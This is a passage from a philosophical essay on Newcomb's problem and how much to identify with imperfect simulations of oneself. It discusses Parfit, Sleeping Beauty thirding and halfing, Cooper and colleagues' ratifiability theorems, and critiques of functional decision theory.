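The defender had answered this challenge by counting anyone with your identity as "me", while the objector preferred to define "me" by continuity or causal interaction. The objector added that even an atom-perfect simulation is only statistically correlated with the original, not causally connected to it. This puzzled the defender, with some reason, because the predictor makes the simulation by scanning you, and the scan causally connects its memories to your life.

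The defender can draw on a more developed view from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit thinks it makes little difference whether the links have their normal cause. If a machine destroyed your body and built a replica elsewhere, he would regard that as about as good as ordinary survival. The objector, who didn't want to be thrown into the sun and then simulated, plainly disagrees.

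Parfit supports his view with a range of imaginary operations that he calls the combined spectrum. At one end surgeons do nothing, and at the other they destroy you and use new matter to build a replica of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. In the cases between, they replace more and more of your cells, and the person who wakes up is less like you and more like Garbo. If there were always a definite answer to whether that person was you, replacing a few more cells would at some point determine whether you survived. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question has no determinate answer, even if you know everything the surgeons did. That leaves a problem about how to choose in such cases.

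The combined spectrum resembles a series of models running from an exact copy of you to something quite unlike you. If Parfit is right, a gradual decline in concern along the series reflects a gradual weakening of the relation that matters, and is not only a way to avoid a sudden jump. He similarly argues that you may rationally care less about your distant future because fewer direct links connect you to yourself in forty years than to yourself tomorrow.

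He thinks this can make it reasonable to care less, but he does not claim that it requires any fixed reduction. He also concedes that no precise definition of enough connectedness would be plausible, although he offers a rough one: at least half the number of direct links that hold from day to day in nearly every actual life. Both w = s and w = s¹⁰⁰ are compatible with his claims, so someone who agrees with him about survival could still have no way to choose between them.

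Parfit's view is also difficult to apply because the model is not an earlier or later stage of the person outside. They share a past, but the person outside will never remember what the model thought in its few seconds of existence. Parfit discusses a real case with this structure, in which sleeping pills erase the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. During that half-hour, you are continuous with your past self but not with the person who will wake up in your bed. That person is continuous with you as you were before the half-hour began. Parfit says that your relation during the half-hour to yourself tomorrow is, in some respects, like a relation to another person.

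Few people would stop caring about tomorrow once the half-hour began, which is probably the best support for the defender's claim that ten seconds of separate experience shouldn't matter. The objector can point out that the person who takes the pill has one body and one brain throughout, whereas the model and the person outside have separate ones. They disagree about whether that difference matters, and neither has shown that the other is mistaken.

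### Concern as a preference

Perhaps people can identify with imperfect simulations to different degrees without any of them being mistaken. The defender described the proposal as a change to your objective, so that you also care about your simulations and about anyone you are a simulation of. Decision theorists don't usually ask where an objective comes from. A collector may pay a fortune for an original painting and nothing for a perfect forgery, and she can use a theory of rational choice to decide how to bid at auctions without settling whether her taste is sensible. Someone who cares fully about exact copies and not at all about near-copies could likewise use such a theory to decide how to act when facing a predictor.

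On this view, the price has a single value once the predictor, your credences and your concern are fixed. Two people may give up different sums to the same predictor, just as two collectors may bid differently for the same painting. The sudden jump isn't a fault in the theory either, because a theory that takes preferences as given has to accept discontinuous ones.

If preferences fix the degree of identification, the defender can no longer show that everyone ought to take one box. A person who wouldn't care about anyone outside the simulation will take both boxes, and the defender has to agree that they are choosing correctly. The defender's claim about what "best for me" means was supposed to rule this out, but the objector rejects that claim about self-interest. The defender also still hasn't provided the account Hanson demands of how far people ought to identify with a model.

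One of the essay's readers thought purely selfish concern causes trouble for any decision theory. Suppose someone will copy you and then ask one copy to choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, you would want him to choose the two scoops, and you would bind him to that choice if you could. Afterwards, if he cares only about himself, he will take the one scoop. The reader's solution was to avoid being selfish in this way and, if he were in a simulation, to want the person outside to be happy too. The example shows that you might have reason to want your copies to care about each other, but not that a copy who already exists and doesn't care is irrational. It is even less clear what the example implies about something that resembles you only roughly.

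Very little concern would be enough for many people to take one box in the standard problem. At even odds and with an influence of 1, anyone who would give up $1,000 so that a stranger could have $1,000,000 cares enough. If the money went to charity, as Neal suggests, even that concern would be unnecessary.

A selfish person facing a larger sum would need a more exact preference. If the transparent box held $400,000 and the odds were even, they would have to know whether they cared more or less than 40% as much about the person outside as about themselves. Some people may have a settled preference about that. Someone who has never thought about rough simulations probably doesn't, and if they asked the defender what to do, the defender would tell them to consult a preference they don't yet have.

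## The view that the choice does not depend on how you identify

The price has two factors, the identification weight w and the model's influence e. If every change in w came with an offsetting change in e, the price would stay the same, and you could know what to do without settling w. Cooper and colleagues prove results close to this. They ask what a causal reasoner would have to believe about who they are to follow the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected payoff when judged before the problem begins. They find that infinitely many beliefs would work and that all of them support the same choices.

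### Two predictors that are right three times in four

A predictor that is right 75% of the time could work in many ways. For example, a garbling predictor always runs a perfect simulation of you, but a quarter of the time it does the opposite of what the simulation's choice calls for. A coin-flipping predictor, the example Cooper and colleagues use, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor runs a perfect simulation of you and acts on the simulation's choice. If it lands heads, the predictor runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. It is always right after tails and right half the time after heads, so it is also right 75% of the time overall.

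If you care fully about the person outside, w is the odds that you are the simulation. The garbling predictor always involves one person and one simulation, so the odds are even and w is 1. The box is full 75% of the time if the simulation takes one box and 25% of the time if it takes two, so e is 0.5. The price is 1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500,000.

The coin-flipping predictor is harder because the number of copies of you depends on the coin. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say one third,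 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Thirding is the rule that your credence in being in a situation should equal the expected number of copies of you in that situation divided by the expected total number of copies. Halfing is the rule that you should keep your original credence in each possible world and divide it evenly among the copies of you in that world.

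With the coin-flipping predictor, you could be the person outside after heads, the person outside after tails, or the simulation after tails. A thirder gives each a credence of one third. The odds of being the simulation are then 1 to 2, so w is 0.5. The simulation fully controls the box, so e is 1 and the price is again $500,000. A halfer gives a credence of one half to the first possibility and a quarter to each of the others. The odds of being the simulation are then 1 to 3, so the price is $333,333.

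The next table adds two more predictors of the same accuracy. Each runs several simulations, consults one at random, and garbles that simulation's choice a quarter of the time.

| What the predictor does | Thirder's credence in being a simulation | w | e | Thirder's price | Halfer's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates you half the time, otherwise flips a coin | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | $500,000 | $333,333 |
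| Always simulates you, then garbles | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Runs two simulations, consults one, then garbles | 2/3 | 2 | 0.25 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Runs 99 simulations, consults one, then garbles | 99/100 | 99 | 0.005 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The objector asked why the chance of being the simulation should be 50% and not 1% or 99%. For a thirder facing a predictor of this accuracy, a credence of 99% leads to the same choice as 50%, but a credence of 1% does not. At 1%, the odds of being the simulation are 1 to 99, and e would have to be 49.5 to make up for them, but a simulation can't change a probability by more than 1.

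### Why the product stays the same

The reason for this pattern is easiest to see with a dependence function, which is the rule that gives the model's probability of each act from your own probability of each act. Let p be your probability of taking one box, and treat filling the opaque box as the model's version of taking one box. For every predictor in the table, the model's probability is

F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

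If you raise p slightly, F(p) rises by half as much. A thirder's odds of being a simulation equal the expected number of simulations for each person outside, and e is how much one of those simulations changes the probability that the box is full. Multiplying the odds by e gives the combined effect of all the simulations, which is the slope of F. If the predictor runs more simulations, you are more likely to be one of them, but each has correspondingly less effect.

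For a predictor with accuracy q, the slope is 2q − 1, so the thirder's price is (2q − 1) × $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same price.

The objector was worried about simulations that are themselves imperfect, unlike the ones so far, where the errors came after a perfect simulation. For a simulation that chooses differently from you one time in ten, the price was w × $1,000,000, with w unknown. Cooper and colleagues would handle this case with a transformation function, which converts your choice into the model's act. If you are the model, it takes one box with a probability of 90% if you decide to take one, and 10% if you decide to take two. The influence of your decision is then 0.8, and with even odds the price is $800,000, the same as if a careless assistant had made the mistakes.

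This lets the objector calculate how much a model's imperfection matters. But it is odd to suppose that you are the model and decide to take one box, and that the model then takes two. If you were the model, whatever it did would presumably be what you did. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and a transformation function is part of such a belief. Someone who wanted to know whether they were in fact the model would need a different kind of argument.

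The beliefs can also conflict with your evidence in a more ordinary way. Cooper and colleagues imagine a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Each twin can see her own shoes, so on the usual view she knows which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless allow her some credence that she is the other twin, because if each twin's choice depends on how the other would choose, a causal reasoner may follow the best policy only if she has that credence. Similarly, you could give some credence to being a simulation that has never heard of the summer camp you remember, provided that its choice still varies with yours. This approach relies on how the model's behaviour depends on yours, so it doesn't need an agreed measure of likeness. You still have to estimate the dependence function, but the predictor's record is evidence about it.

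### What the halfer should do instead

The choice does depend on some beliefs about who you are, because the halfer's price changed from one predictor to another. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. A halfer who follows CDT takes one box if the predictor garbles and two if it flips a coin, although both predictors are right equally often. Judged beforehand, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000, so two-boxing with the coin-flipping predictor gets the halfer $100,000 less on average.

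This does not settle the open dispute between halfers and thirders in the thirders' favor. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a natural way to try to settle it, which is to turn Sleeping Beauty into a series of decisions, see which actions each side's credences recommend, and ask whether those actions are reasonable. The coin-flipping predictor is such a test, but its result depends on the decision theory paired with the credences.

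Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats both copies' choices as evidence about the outcome. After tails, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, whichever copy you are. A halfer gives tails a credence of one half, so under EDT the price is $500,000, which is the ex ante figure. A thirder gives tails a credence of two thirds, so the price is $666,667. This is too high because the thirder's greater credence in tails already reflects the extra copy, and EDT then counts that copy's choice again.

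*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes both successful pairings, a form of halfing with EDT and thirding with CDT, as natural ways to choose when you may have forgotten earlier moves. So the test only gives a causal reasoner who wants the ex ante optimal policy a practical reason to be a thirder, and doesn't establish how confident Sleeping Beauty should be.

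### The driver who can't tell which exit he has reached

Cooper and colleagues extend a result about forgetfulness that doesn't involve predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

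If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, and calculates that leaving the highway is worth 2 on average. He has learnt nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, yet he wants to abandon his plan.

Now suppose he can randomise, and continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets 1 if he continues twice and 4 if he continues once and then exits, so his expected payoff is

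p² + 4p(1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest, at four thirds, when p is two thirds. Piccione and Rubinstein propose that the driver's beliefs at an intersection should match long-run frequencies, which is thirding applied to intersections. In every three trips, he reaches the first intersection three times and the second twice on average, so his credence that he is at the first should be 0.6.

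The conflict remains if he uses these credences to choose a new probability for both intersections at once, because he would then want to continue with a probability of only one third. Piccione and Rubinstein remove the conflict by treating him as a group of selves, one at each intersection, who act separately and take each other's behaviour as given.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability two thirds wherever else he has to choose. If he is at the first intersection, exiting gets him 0, while continuing gets him 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 2. If he is at the second, continuing gets him 1 and exiting gets him 4. Continuing is therefore worth

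0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0

more than exiting. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change his plan.

A policy gives the probability with which you take each act. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if, assuming you follow it everywhere else, no act has better expected causal effects here and now than the acts it tells you to take. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that for thirders, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable when every choice is made by you or an exact copy of you following the same policy. A halfer would have credence two thirds that he was at the first intersection. Continuing would then be worth a third of a unit more than exiting, so he would want to abandon the ex ante optimal policy.

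### Dorothea and her sleeping twin

If every predictor could be treated as running exact copies, the driver result would cover every version of Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues test this idea with a story about twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have been caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, and she wakes twice to make the decision. She counts as having cooperated only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence.

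| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The numbers are Dorothea's payoffs. Defecting always gains her 2, but the twins think alike, so her own probability of cooperating, p, is evidence about Theodora's. In one version of the story, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

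Unlike the dependence functions for the predictors above, this one is a curve, but exact copies can still produce it. On each awakening, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then do what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. She would then cooperate with probability F(p). Theodora wakes twice, so there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and a thirder in Dorothea's position should have a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

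Three policies are ratifiable, and their expected payoffs are easy to calculate.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Always defecting is ratifiable because a simulation's choice is one vote out of three. If the other two simulations are certain to defect, one vote to cooperate changes nothing, and if Dorothea is the real one, she loses 2 by cooperating. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because one defection can't change the majority either. A simulation's vote matters only if the other two disagree, so Dorothea has a causal reason to cooperate only if she thinks her copies might choose differently from one another. At about 0.36 and about 0.88, the expected gain from cooperating equals the expected loss.

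The last policy in the table is the ex ante optimal one, as the theory predicts. But the middle one is also ratifiable, and it is the worst policy available to Theodora. A causal reasoner who expects to cooperate 36% of the time has no reason to do anything else, although always defecting or always cooperating would do better. So the simulation argument, even with thirding and full concern, doesn't always pick out a single policy. Every admissible way of identifying with Theodora's simulations gives the same three policies, so this isn't caused by arbitrariness in identification.

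### How much freedom the beliefs have

Cooper and colleagues point out that if any simulation model fits a problem, infinitely many do. For example, Theodora could run a fourth simulation each time and ignore it, or run a hundred and ignore 97. The extra simulations would raise Dorothea's credence that she was a simulation and lower the average influence of a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that all the models that fit a problem give the same ratifiable policies.

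Some problems can't be modelled exactly in this way. If Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root of Dorothea's, no finite number of simulated choices will reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. If she plans to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), so the chance that she cooperates both times is 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's expected payoff is then 0.8p + 2.1, which increases with p, so she should plan to cooperate for certain.

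To decide whether a policy is ratifiable, though, Dorothea only has to know what would happen if she departed from it slightly. A short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so Cooper and colleagues need the simulations to match the dependence function only near the policy she expects to follow. They also describe a more direct method called generalised generalised thirding. Dorothea gives each person or thing that depends on her a weight, treats the weight like a number of copies, and reduces the influence of her choice in proportion to it. She can use any weight above a certain minimum.

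They work through the medication example with both methods. With one simulation on each of Theodora's awakenings, Dorothea's credence that she is deciding for Theodora is 2/3, and the causal benefit of cooperating is 4/15. With the weights they pick for the direct method, her credence is 5/6 and the benefit is 1/6. The benefits differ only because the total weight is 3 with the first method and 4.8 with the second. Multiplying each benefit by its total weight gives 0.8 both times, which is also the rate at which her expected payoff rises with p. Using different weights changes the size of the benefit but not its sign, so it can't change the recommendation.

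The general theorem has the same form. If the dependence function has a slope everywhere, then under every admissible belief the ratifiable policies are those at which the ex ante expected payoff doesn't slope upwards in the direction of any act. The best policy always meets this condition, since an upward slope would lead to a better one. But a policy at the bottom of a dip can also meet it, because the slope there is zero. This is why cooperating about 36% of the time was ratifiable for Dorothea in the first version of her story. Credences, weights and numbers of simulations don't appear in the condition, so they don't affect which policies are ratifiable.

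Cooper and colleagues get a weaker result for dependence functions that are continuous but have sharp corners. They replace the function with a sequence of increasingly close approximations, each of which can be modelled with simulations. Whatever approximations you use, you can pick a ratifiable policy for each so that the policies converge to the ex ante optimal ones. But an approximation can stay close to the true function while having many small wiggles, and each wiggle may create new ratifiable policies. With strange enough approximations, these ratifiable policies could approach almost any policy.

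*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's separate selves to games with several players, and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. So a causal reasoner always has a ratifiable policy, one that they could stick to, at least when all the dependence comes from exact copies who can randomise.

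### The game with two simulations

The same method applies to a game that one commenter posed to the defender. Omega asks for $101 after heads and, after tails, gives $100 to anyone it predicts would have paid. This analysis assumes Omega runs its two simulations only after tails.

A thirder has a credence of 2/3 that she is a simulation. She multiplies this by $100, subtracts a third of $101, and calculates an expected benefit of $33, so she pays. But this calculation assumes that each simulation decides by itself whether Omega hands over the $100, and the commenter didn't say how Omega combines the simulations' answers.

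Suppose Omega consults one of the two simulations at random. Each simulation then has an influence of one half, so the expected gain from paying is 2/3 × 1/2 × $100, or $33.33, and the expected cost is 1/3 × $101, or $33.67. She should refuse, because paying loses her about 33 cents on average. This matches the average loss of 50 cents per game, divided among an average of 1.5 copies of her. With this version of Omega, the defender was right that the two simulations can't each control the decision.

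Now suppose Omega hands over the money only if both simulations pay. If she expects to pay with probability p, her expected payoff in dollars is

50p² − 50.5p.

Three policies are ratifiable: always refusing, which gets her nothing; always paying, which loses 50 cents a game; and paying with probability 0.505, which loses about $12.75 a game. Always paying is ratifiable because she expects the other simulation to pay. If she is a simulation, her payment then makes the difference between $100 and nothing, and the calculation that gave a benefit of $33 is correct. So a thirder who expects herself to pay will keep paying, even though she would have been better off if she had always refused.

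In another version, Omega hands over the money if either simulation pays. Always refusing is not ratifiable, because if she expects to refuse, a simulation that paid would win the $100 on its own, and neither is always paying, because if she expects to pay, a simulation's payment is unnecessary. The only ratifiable policy is to pay with probability 0.495, which is also the best policy and gains her about $12.25 a game.

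The version in which both simulations must pay also explains the price of $2,000,000 for a predictor that fills the box only if two simulations both take one box. The probability that the box is full is p², which has a slope of 2 at p = 1, so someone who is certain to take one box has a causal reason to keep doing so unless the transparent box holds more than $2,000,000. But this probability rises by only 1 between p = 0 and p = 1, so one-boxing is never worth more than $1,000,000 in advance. If the transparent box held $1,500,000, taking one box would be ratifiable but would lose $500,000. For the predictors in the first table, the slope equals the total rise because their dependence functions are straight lines. For other predictors, w × e gives the right price for a small change in policy but may be a poor guide to whether the whole policy is good.

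### Predictors that break the theorems

The theorems also require the dependence function to be continuous. Cooper and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong without continuity. The day before you receive a bottle of wine, a predictor poisons it if there is any chance, however small, that you will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, no wine 0, and poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink.

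But suppose you are certain that you won't drink the wine. If you are the predictor's model, your choice makes no difference, because the person outside will leave the bottle alone whether or not it is poisoned. If you are the person outside, the predictor has foreseen that you won't drink, so the wine is safe and you would enjoy it. You therefore have a causal reason to drink and none to abstain, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

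Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief avoids this. They count a theory as reasonable if, under it, you give some credence to being any exact copy of yourself who exists, think that copy more likely to do something if you choose it, and give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. Someone who is sure not to drink could keep to the best policy by believing that they might be holding a poisoned bottle, but the last condition rules this out because they know there is no such bottle.

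The objector worried that the simulation argument would produce a sudden jump when the simulation stopped being exact. In the wine story, the simulation can be as accurate as you like. The jump is in how the predictor responds to your policy, so it would cause a problem however you identified with the model. Few real predictors would be this sensitive, since they would need extraordinary evidence to distinguish someone who never drinks from someone who drinks once in a billion times. A predictor that detected only larger differences might respond to small ones gradually, and then the theorems would apply.

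Copies must also be able to randomise separately. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, you can buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a box chosen at random if the simulation buys neither. If you and the simulation can each toss your own coin, your best policy is to buy a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. But if your coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, any box you buy will be empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. This policy isn't ratifiable, because if you expect the simulation to buy nothing, each box holds $1.50 on average and costs only $1. This case is more worrying than the wine when the predictor is accurate, because a very detailed simulation might reproduce whatever process in your brain you were using as a coin.

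A causalist might also reject the standard by which Cooper and colleagues call a policy best. They calculate a policy's ex ante payoff by treating the policy as evidence about what the predictor does, as an evidential decision theorist would. Suppose a predictor reads your genes at birth. Committing at age twenty to one-box would not affect your genes, so CDT would advise against it, setting aside any chance that you are a simulation. The ex ante policy that Cooper and colleagues are trying to recover is still to one-box. Their results show how a causal reasoner can arrive at that policy, but they don't give the reasoner an independent reason to want it.

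### The concern that remains

All these results assume that you care about the same final outcome whichever copy you are. Cooper and colleagues give the agent one set of payoffs that depends on how the whole problem ends, so a simulation values a dollar for the person outside as much as that person does. In the price formula, this means L is 1 throughout.

A lower L reduces the price in proportion, and nothing in the theorems compensates for it. A thirder with 40% concern would pay $200,000 for every predictor in the first table, whether it ran one simulation or 99. With 80% concern, the thirder would pay $400,000. For an imperfect model, concern might depend on likeness. At 90% accuracy and a likeness of 0.9, someone whose concern equalled the likeness would pay $720,000, while someone whose concern equalled its tenth power would pay about $279,000.

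A defender of full concern could appeal to the ex ante standpoint again. Before the predictor makes its prediction, you would want any model of you to care about you completely, because otherwise it might take two boxes and leave you with an empty one. But you would also want the predictor's careless assistant to care about you completely, and he isn't irrational if he doesn't. An existing model with no interest in the person outside can likewise agree that its indifference is bad for that person without being irrational.

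If a simulated Dorothea cares less than about 57% as much about the real Dorothea's sentence as the real Dorothea does, the two policies that involve some cooperation are no longer ratifiable. Dorothea should then always defect, whatever her credence that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

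## The view that sameness of algorithm settles who counts as you

Whether the model cares about the person outside matters only if you might be the model. Functional decision theorists think the person outside has a reason of their own to take one box, even if they are entirely selfish and certain that they aren't a simulation. On this view, your decision settles the output of a procedure that the predictor has already run or worked out, so you should expect the prediction to match your decision.

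Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an early version of this view. He and Nate Soares set out a later version in their 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*, which is a different work from the critical essay of the same name.

### One function computed in several places

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both display 7336 if people enter 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Their displays subjunctively depend on the same function, which means that both would be different if the sum had a different answer. The same isn't true of their colours. Suppose both calculators happen to be pink. The one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

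Decisions can depend on a shared function too. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, reasoning in the same way about a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice doesn't affect her twin's. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if their shared reasoning led to each choice. Both would choose the same way, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

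Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to run the agent's decision procedure and needs only an accurate mental representation of it, which they describe as a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. Their predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent can expect $990,000 if her procedure returns one box and $11,000 if it returns two. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 but lowers the expected contents of the opaque box by $980,000, the same as under EDT.

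FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard version of EDT, you should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, following FDT, would smoke. The cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of your decision, so your risk would be the same if your decision procedure had a different output.

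To apply CDT or FDT formally, you can draw a graph with arrows showing what depends on what. In CDT, you imagine changing your act and recalculate whatever the arrows from it lead to. In FDT, you imagine changing the output of your decision function, which has arrows leading both to your act and to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. They admit that nobody has explained how to discover the arrows from a decision function's output by observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

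### Every instance of the computation, or one of them

FDT can seem to require you to identify with everything that runs your algorithm. In his comments on timeless decision theory, Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* covers similar problems, distinguished two ways of understanding this requirement. You can regard yourself as an abstract computation with several approximate physical instances, and ask what that computation brings about. Or you can regard yourself as one physical agent among those instances, and ask what would be true of the others if you chose a certain act. Drescher believed that both express the same theory and lead to the same choices.

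Drescher found it plausible to identify nearly exact copies with the computation they share, but he hesitated to do the same for people who differ. His example was a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against Yudkowsky. He thought they shared a decision computation at some level of abstraction, which would let both cooperate. But Drescher wanted points for himself and not for Yudkowsky, and the shared computation favored neither man, so he was reluctant to say that either of them was that computation. He preferred to reason that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

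On this second approach, you only need to know what the predictor's model would have done if you had chosen differently. You don't need to suspect that you are the model or care about it, so the calculation leaves out both parts of the identification weight w, the odds and the concern.

A functional decision theorist can also go further than Drescher and say that, if you have an exact copy, there is no fact about which of the two you are. "You" then refers to both until their experiences diverge. But a whole person is usually much more than a decision algorithm. Someone who takes one box after comparing two expected sums does a calculation that many other people could do, and that a predictor could reproduce while knowing little else about them. In Aaronson's story, by contrast, the narrator's choice depended on words he remembered from summer camp, so only a model with those memories would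 have shared his algorithm.

This view improves on overall likeness, because a model that has never heard of the camp can be a perfect match if the camp plays no part in your decision. But you still have to say how much detail belongs to the algorithm. If you include everything, only exact copies share it, but if you include only the instruction to choose the better option, you share it with people who take both boxes, since they also think they are choosing the better option.

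### Predictors that run only something similar

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfection in the predictor's model weakens the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. They compare the model to a calculator that might give a wrong answer because a cosmic ray has hit its circuits. This comparison suits a faithful copy that occasionally malfunctions better than a model that works differently from you and usually reaches the same answer.

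In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that if the predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of you, its output should still vary with yours when you imagine choosing differently. They concede that FDT needs a full theory of functional similarity and that none exists yet.

Two of Levinstein and Soares's examples show what such a theory would have to explain. In the first, Death finds people by using an appointment book that reliably lists where they will be. In the second, a predictor looks only at eye colour. You have blue eyes, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Neither Death nor the predictor runs your algorithm, but Levinstein and Soares treat the two cases differently. They hold that your entry in the book depends on your decision procedure, even though Death may know nothing about how you think. They see no such dependence in the eye-colour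 case, so they would take both boxes.

They suggest that you can partly detect the difference from your own probabilities. Once you know your eye colour, you learn nothing more about the prediction from your choice. You know of no similar fact that explains the entry in Death's book. But if you learned that the book's author had copied the entries from a table of eye colours, you would presumably have to stop treating your entry as dependent on your decision.

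William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people are like the eye-colour method. The predictor might know only whether you are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Or it might know how you have behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box your favourite colour to tempt you. None of these predictors runs your algorithm or anything similar, so FDT would recommend taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

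The Scottish example needs a small change. If you know that you are Scottish, you can, like Neal's philosophy student, work out the prediction before you choose, so EDT also recommends two boxes. Suppose instead that the tendency runs in families, and that you were adopted and don't know where your birth parents came from. Taking one box is then evidence that you are Scottish and that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends one box, while FDT apparently still recommends two. Functional decision theorists may be content with that, as Levinstein and Soares are in the eye-colour case.

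Another reply is that nationality may be connected with part of your algorithm. Suppose that 80% of Scots take one box, and that one Scot in ten, including you, does so because of a story they heard as children. If your reasoning from the story had led you to take two boxes, the others who follow it would have done the same, and the share of one-boxers would have been 70%. A predictor who fills the box for anyone from a nation where most people take one box would still have filled yours, so the price is $0. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the national share, the influence is 0.1 and the price is $100,000.

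But it would be $500,000 if half of all Scots reasoned enough like you that their choices would change with yours. The objector had asked how much like you a simulation must be before it counts, and a functional decision theorist who gives this reply has to answer nearly the same question about the Scots.

### A series of predictors with a jump in it

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes your choice depend on tiny differences in the world. He starts with a physical process, S, which is like the lesion. It tends to make people take one box, and it also affects whether the opaque box contains money. The correlation is merely statistical, so under FDT you should take both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the money through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make you a one-boxer, and fills the box. MacAskill presumes that functional decision theorists would now take one box, and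 he asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through an agent. There could also be agents who understand what they are doing only partly or not at all, so at some level of sophistication the right choice under FDT would suddenly change.

In his second series, S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor until it is one, with no additional agent involved. At some point, a tiny physical change in S would have to switch the recommendation from two boxes to one.

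The first series is less of a problem than MacAskill suggests. An agent who only checks for S is like the predictor who checks eye colour, and Levinstein and Soares would take both boxes against that predictor. The recommendation should change only if the agent uses S to work out how you will reason. The second series is harder to answer, because S itself changes by imperceptible steps into a process that works out how you will reason.

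One response is that every theory based on expected utility has switching points. EDT's recommendation in the standard problem changes when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and nobody objects to this. But at that point, one box and two boxes have equal expected payoffs, so it hardly matters which you take. The prices below, all for predictors who are right 99% of the time, show why MacAskill's jump is different.

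| Basis of the prediction | Price under EDT | Price under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate representation of your algorithm | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| A trait you can't detect in yourself | $980,000 | $0 |
| Something in between | $980,000 | Depends on whether it counts as representing your algorithm |

If a process either represents your algorithm or doesn't, the FDT price drops by $980,000 at some point in the series, even though the predictor's accuracy never changes.

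A functional decision theorist can make the jump less abrupt by allowing for uncertainty. Levinstein and Soares let an agent who doesn't know which graph is correct average over several, weighting each by her credence in it. Suppose you have credence r that the prediction depends on your algorithm, and credence 1 − r that the correlation is merely statistical. The price is r × $980,000. As the process becomes less like a predictor, r can fall gradually, and the price will fall with it. With $1,000 in the transparent box, you should take one box as long as r exceeds about 0.1%.

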